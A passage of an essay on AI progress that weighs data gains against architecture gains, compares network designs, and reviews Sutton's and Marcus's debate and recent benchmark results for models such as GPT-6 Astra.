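Much of the improvement since 2017 may have come from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published transformer recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained networks with different combinations of the two. By 2025, better text had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The recipe changes included both architecture and training method.

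The two savings overlap. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to a small network and got a 7.9-fold gain, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Multiplying the separately measured benefits of many inventions can therefore overstate engineers' progress.

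Patel and Han's largest run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful filtering helps small networks more, because a small network has no capacity to spare for low-quality text. They scored the networks mostly with easy multiple-choice questions, which favours training text that resembles such questions. They also point out that many changes to the model kept long training runs on thousands of chips from breaking down and weren't meant to save computation. Without those changes, developers couldn't have used the larger computing budgets.

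Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the same case by comparing what models were trained on. Llama 2, a 2023 model, learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small network trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 per cent of the larger network's ability for about 3 per cent of the training computation, although the larger network had to be trained first.

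Choosing and writing training text is also a search, but it differs from evolution's search for a brain because it changes what the learner experiences. People can do it without knowing anything about how a brain learns. It also doesn't always produce a better learner. Training a model on exam questions will raise its exam scores even if it gets no better at learning new things.

### Different designs with the same computation

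If only a very special architecture could learn well, networks with different designs should perform very differently given the same computation. The clearest test is in image recognition. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and reported that it needed two to four times less computation than an older type of convolutional network. Many researchers concluded that built-in assumptions about space help when there is little training data but limit performance when there is a lot. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) disputed this with an updated convolutional network that matched or beat transformers of similar size.

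In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images. They compared their results with published results for transformers and estimated how long each type of network would take to train on the same Google chips.

| Network | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training time (chip core-hours) |
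|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The transformers' scores come from other papers, whose networks trained on a three-billion-image version of the collection, and NFNets had the advantage of being optimised for these chips. The small differences in the table therefore mean little. But an architecture that assumes a good deal about space scored almost the same as one that assumes much less. This is what we would expect from the image-blurring example when data is plentiful, except that the convolutional network's assumptions didn't hurt its performance either.

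In language models, the main alternatives to the transformer replace some or all of the standard attention with linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size instead of comparing every token with all the earlier ones. According to *Every Attention Matters* (2025), linear attention alone performs about as well as standard attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving specific details from earlier in a text. Networks that mix the two, for instance with one standard layer after every seven linear ones, had a lower loss than pure transformers with the same amount of computation and were at least as good at retrieval.

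*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It trained transformers, linear networks and hybrids of 60 million to 760 million parameters on identical data. The hybrids had a clearly lower value of *B*, the constant that multiplies the data term in the scaling law, but the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrids therefore reduce the data needed by a constant factor. If the data exponent *β* is 0.28, as in one well-known fit for transformers, lowering *B* by 10 per cent cuts the data needed for the same data term by about 31 per cent.

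*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, had a lower loss than transformers for the same amount of computation, in models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper, so an independent test would be welcome. If the result holds, the poor slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured is specific to the older LSTM design and does not apply to every network that reads one token at a time.

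Good architectures don't seem to be rare, then, at least near the ones people have already found. But the successful designs have a lot in common, including many stacked layers, learning by gradient descent and techniques that keep the gradients stable. Smith and colleagues limit their conclusion to "sensibly designed" networks, meaning ones that are expressive enough and let training signals pass through. Researchers took decades to get deep networks right, and comparing only the successful designs can't show how hard that was.

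### The Bitter Lesson and what AlphaZero had built in

Rich Sutton drew on this kind of history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the essay that Grimmer cites against hand-written learning rules. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that used massive search, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls and a method that scales overtakes it. He concludes that researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

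If Sutton is right, engineers can ignore most of what evolution put into the brain. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already argued the opposite. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) examines DeepMind's game-playing programs, which their developers described as learning from a blank slate. Marcus treats an agent's abilities as the result of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have minimal innate algorithms and no innate representations or knowledge.

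AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, but it started with a lot built in. Its programmers gave it the board, the rules, convolution, and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for exploring possible sequences of moves. They also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated. They left this out of the chess version, AlphaZero, because it isn't true of chess. Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had much less built in. He suspects that the Atari player would have failed at Go, though he had no result to cite.

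Part of this disagreement is about words. Tree search is innate by Marcus's definition, but Sutton names search as one of the two methods that scale, and he accepts convolution in vision. The rules of Go are a better example of innate knowledge for Marcus. But DeepMind's later program MuZero planned using learned predictions of the consequences of moves instead of the rules, and it played Go about as well as AlphaZero. MuZero could do without this most specific knowledge but still relied on the more general method of tree search, which fits Sutton's view slightly better.

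A different objection, made by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and summarised in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), is that search and learning worked in Sutton's examples only because people chose suitable architectures for them. This is true, and it matters more to the question of evolution than who wins the argument over Go, because somebody has to find the meta-methods and Sutton doesn't say how long that takes.

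*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) replies directly to Sutton. It argues that his examples come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. Marcus gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 continued that there were now seventeen. Marcus thought that more data and small improvements to the architecture would not be enough to make such a system reliable.

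Leading models can now solve puzzles like this one, mostly because of scale, better data and further training with rewards. Marcus was therefore too pessimistic about how far the approach could go. His central claim is harder to refute because it is conditional. He wrote that systems would keep failing as GPT-2 did if they lacked structured internal models of the world, and a network might acquire such models through training. Language models are also an awkward success for Sutton. He wants agents that can discover things as people do, without containing what people have discovered, but a model trained on the internet contains much of it.

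### Design changes compared with mutations

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares engineers' search with evolution's. Spiro collected 935 published *ablations*, experiments that remove or alter one component of a finished network to see what it contributes. Among the 568 that removed a component, 68 per cent made the network worse, 19 per cent made no real difference and 13 per cent made it better. Spiro compares this 13 per cent with a beneficial share of 1 to 6 per cent for mutations in living things, and interprets the difference as the advantage of directed search over blind search.

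The way Spiro collected the experiments undermines this. He chose 140 of them by hand from landmark papers. For the other 795, he searched for papers containing the phrase "ablation study" and had a language model extract the numbers. None of the hand-picked experiments was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent of the extracted ones. Spiro explains that the hand-picked set contained only removals, while the extracted set also included substitutions. But the 13 per cent figure also covers only removals, 568 of them. If these include all 140 hand-picked cases, about 17 per cent of the remaining removals must have been beneficial. The difference between the two collection methods, for removals alone, would then be bigger than the difference between AI and biology.

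Ablations also don't measure how often engineers' attempts to improve a design succeed. Researchers usually publish them to show that each part of a new design is useful, so a "beneficial" removal means that a part did harm. Most failed ideas are never published. The biological data are weak too, because Spiro had to reconstruct them from published summaries for all but two organisms.

Even taken at face value, the result would explain little of the engineers' advantage. If 13 per cent of trials are beneficial rather than 1 to 6 per cent, each trial is between 2 and 13 times as likely to help, but a large training run uses 14 orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

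Spiro's catalogue lists 125 named architectures from between 2012 and 2024. If researchers tried a thousand variants of each, they made 125,000 trials, a tiny number compared with evolution's. Several ideas, including attention and gating (letting a network control which information passes through), appeared independently in four or five places, which suggests that they weren't very hard to find. But researchers read each other's papers, so these inventions were less independent than the evolution of eyes in octopuses and humans.

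### Human abilities without a brain's wiring

Zador argued in 2019 that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match human general intelligence. Developers no longer publish the full designs of their leading models, but nothing known suggests that these models' wiring was copied from a brain. Their abilities are therefore a fair test of his claim.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. In July, according to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, which are programs that connect a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the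 same for every developer's model, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

The first figure is the right one for comparing models. The second shows that most of what Astra lacked on this test was a better way of handling its working memory, and that engineers could supply it in software around the model. Marcus could fairly count that software as built-in structure, but engineers made it in months at most, without an evolutionary search.

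In July 2025, the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI says the others could contain errors. AI has also progressed in subjects without checkable answers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money.

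These results contradict a strong version of Zador's claim, that each high-level human ability needs brain-like wiring, but not a weaker version, that a machine with a different structure will have a different mixture of strengths. The AI systems' mixture is still odd. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A person with Astra's mathematical ability would presumably need less supervision.

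None of these tests involves a body, and Zador expected evolution to contribute most to physical skill. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that robots controlled by a transformer could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, though they were slow and sometimes failed. That result is more than a year old, so it sets only a lower limit on what robots can do now. It suggests that the same family of architectures can learn to control a body given enough suitable experience, although tidying a bedroom requires far less agility than a squirrel has.

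The other doubtful ability is learning on the job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay an industry to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argues that nobody would need to do this if a human-like learner were close, because such a learner would pick up the skills at work. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company that teaches a model Excel once can copy the skill into millions of conversations, which would be worthwhile even if the model learned quickly. Still, because models are trained this way, their high scores on familiar kinds of work are poor evidence that they can learn unfamiliar ones.

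### The case for another architecture

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of convolutional networks, told Alliancy (September 2026) that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors. If a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that a model can never notice and correct a mistake, and models now do both. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests become unreliable beyond that length, but 16 hours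 is already far longer than the formula would allow at any plausible error rate.

A better argument of his concerns experience. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some two megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerves. That makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of the visual stream is repetitive, but it contains things that people seldom write down, such as how a cloth folds. LeCun thinks that a machine should learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. Predicting every pixel would waste its effort on details that nobody can foresee, such as the movement of individual leaves. He also wants the machine to plan with these predictions, as part of a larger design like the one he sketched with Dupoux and Malik.

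The case for Yann LeCun's approach supports new data and a new training objective more clearly than a new network. What LeCun calls an architecture is largely an arrangement of existing parts. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which follows his approach, is built from vision transformers. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

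Ilya Sutskever's doubts are less specific. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he describes an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research beginning in 2026. His dates match the findings on algorithmic progress reasonably well, since researchers introduced the transformer in the first age and mostly exploited it in the second. But the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores came after he said this, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the jump came from new ideas. Expansión reported in September 2026 that Marcus still denies that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is one.

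### What engineers have managed without evolution's search

The record of AI, unlike evolution's success, is evidence of how good engineers are. Engineers have built systems that do research mathematics, hold conversations and work out unfamiliar games. Even if the whole field has used ten thousand times the computation that trained Grok 4, the total is about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or about one 20-billionth of Cotra's evolution anchor. Engineers clearly didn't need a search on evolution's scale to produce these abilities.

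The engineers still benefited from evolution's search, because evolved brains produced both the training text and the engineers' own judgement. A civilisation of machines with no such text might need a much larger search to reach the same point. Developers have the text, so this matters in practice only for abilities that the text covers poorly. Written records contain little about how to control a body or learn a job over months, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that these abilities will be as easy to engineer.

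The record is also too short to show how long the next discovery would take, if one is needed. Gundlach and colleagues found one change of architecture that improved the slope in the 11 years they studied. If such discoveries occur at random and at a steady rate, finding one in 11 years is consistent with an average wait of anywhere from 2 years to more than 400. The rate has probably risen, since far more people and machines are being used in the search than in 2012, but researchers may also have found the easiest improvements first.
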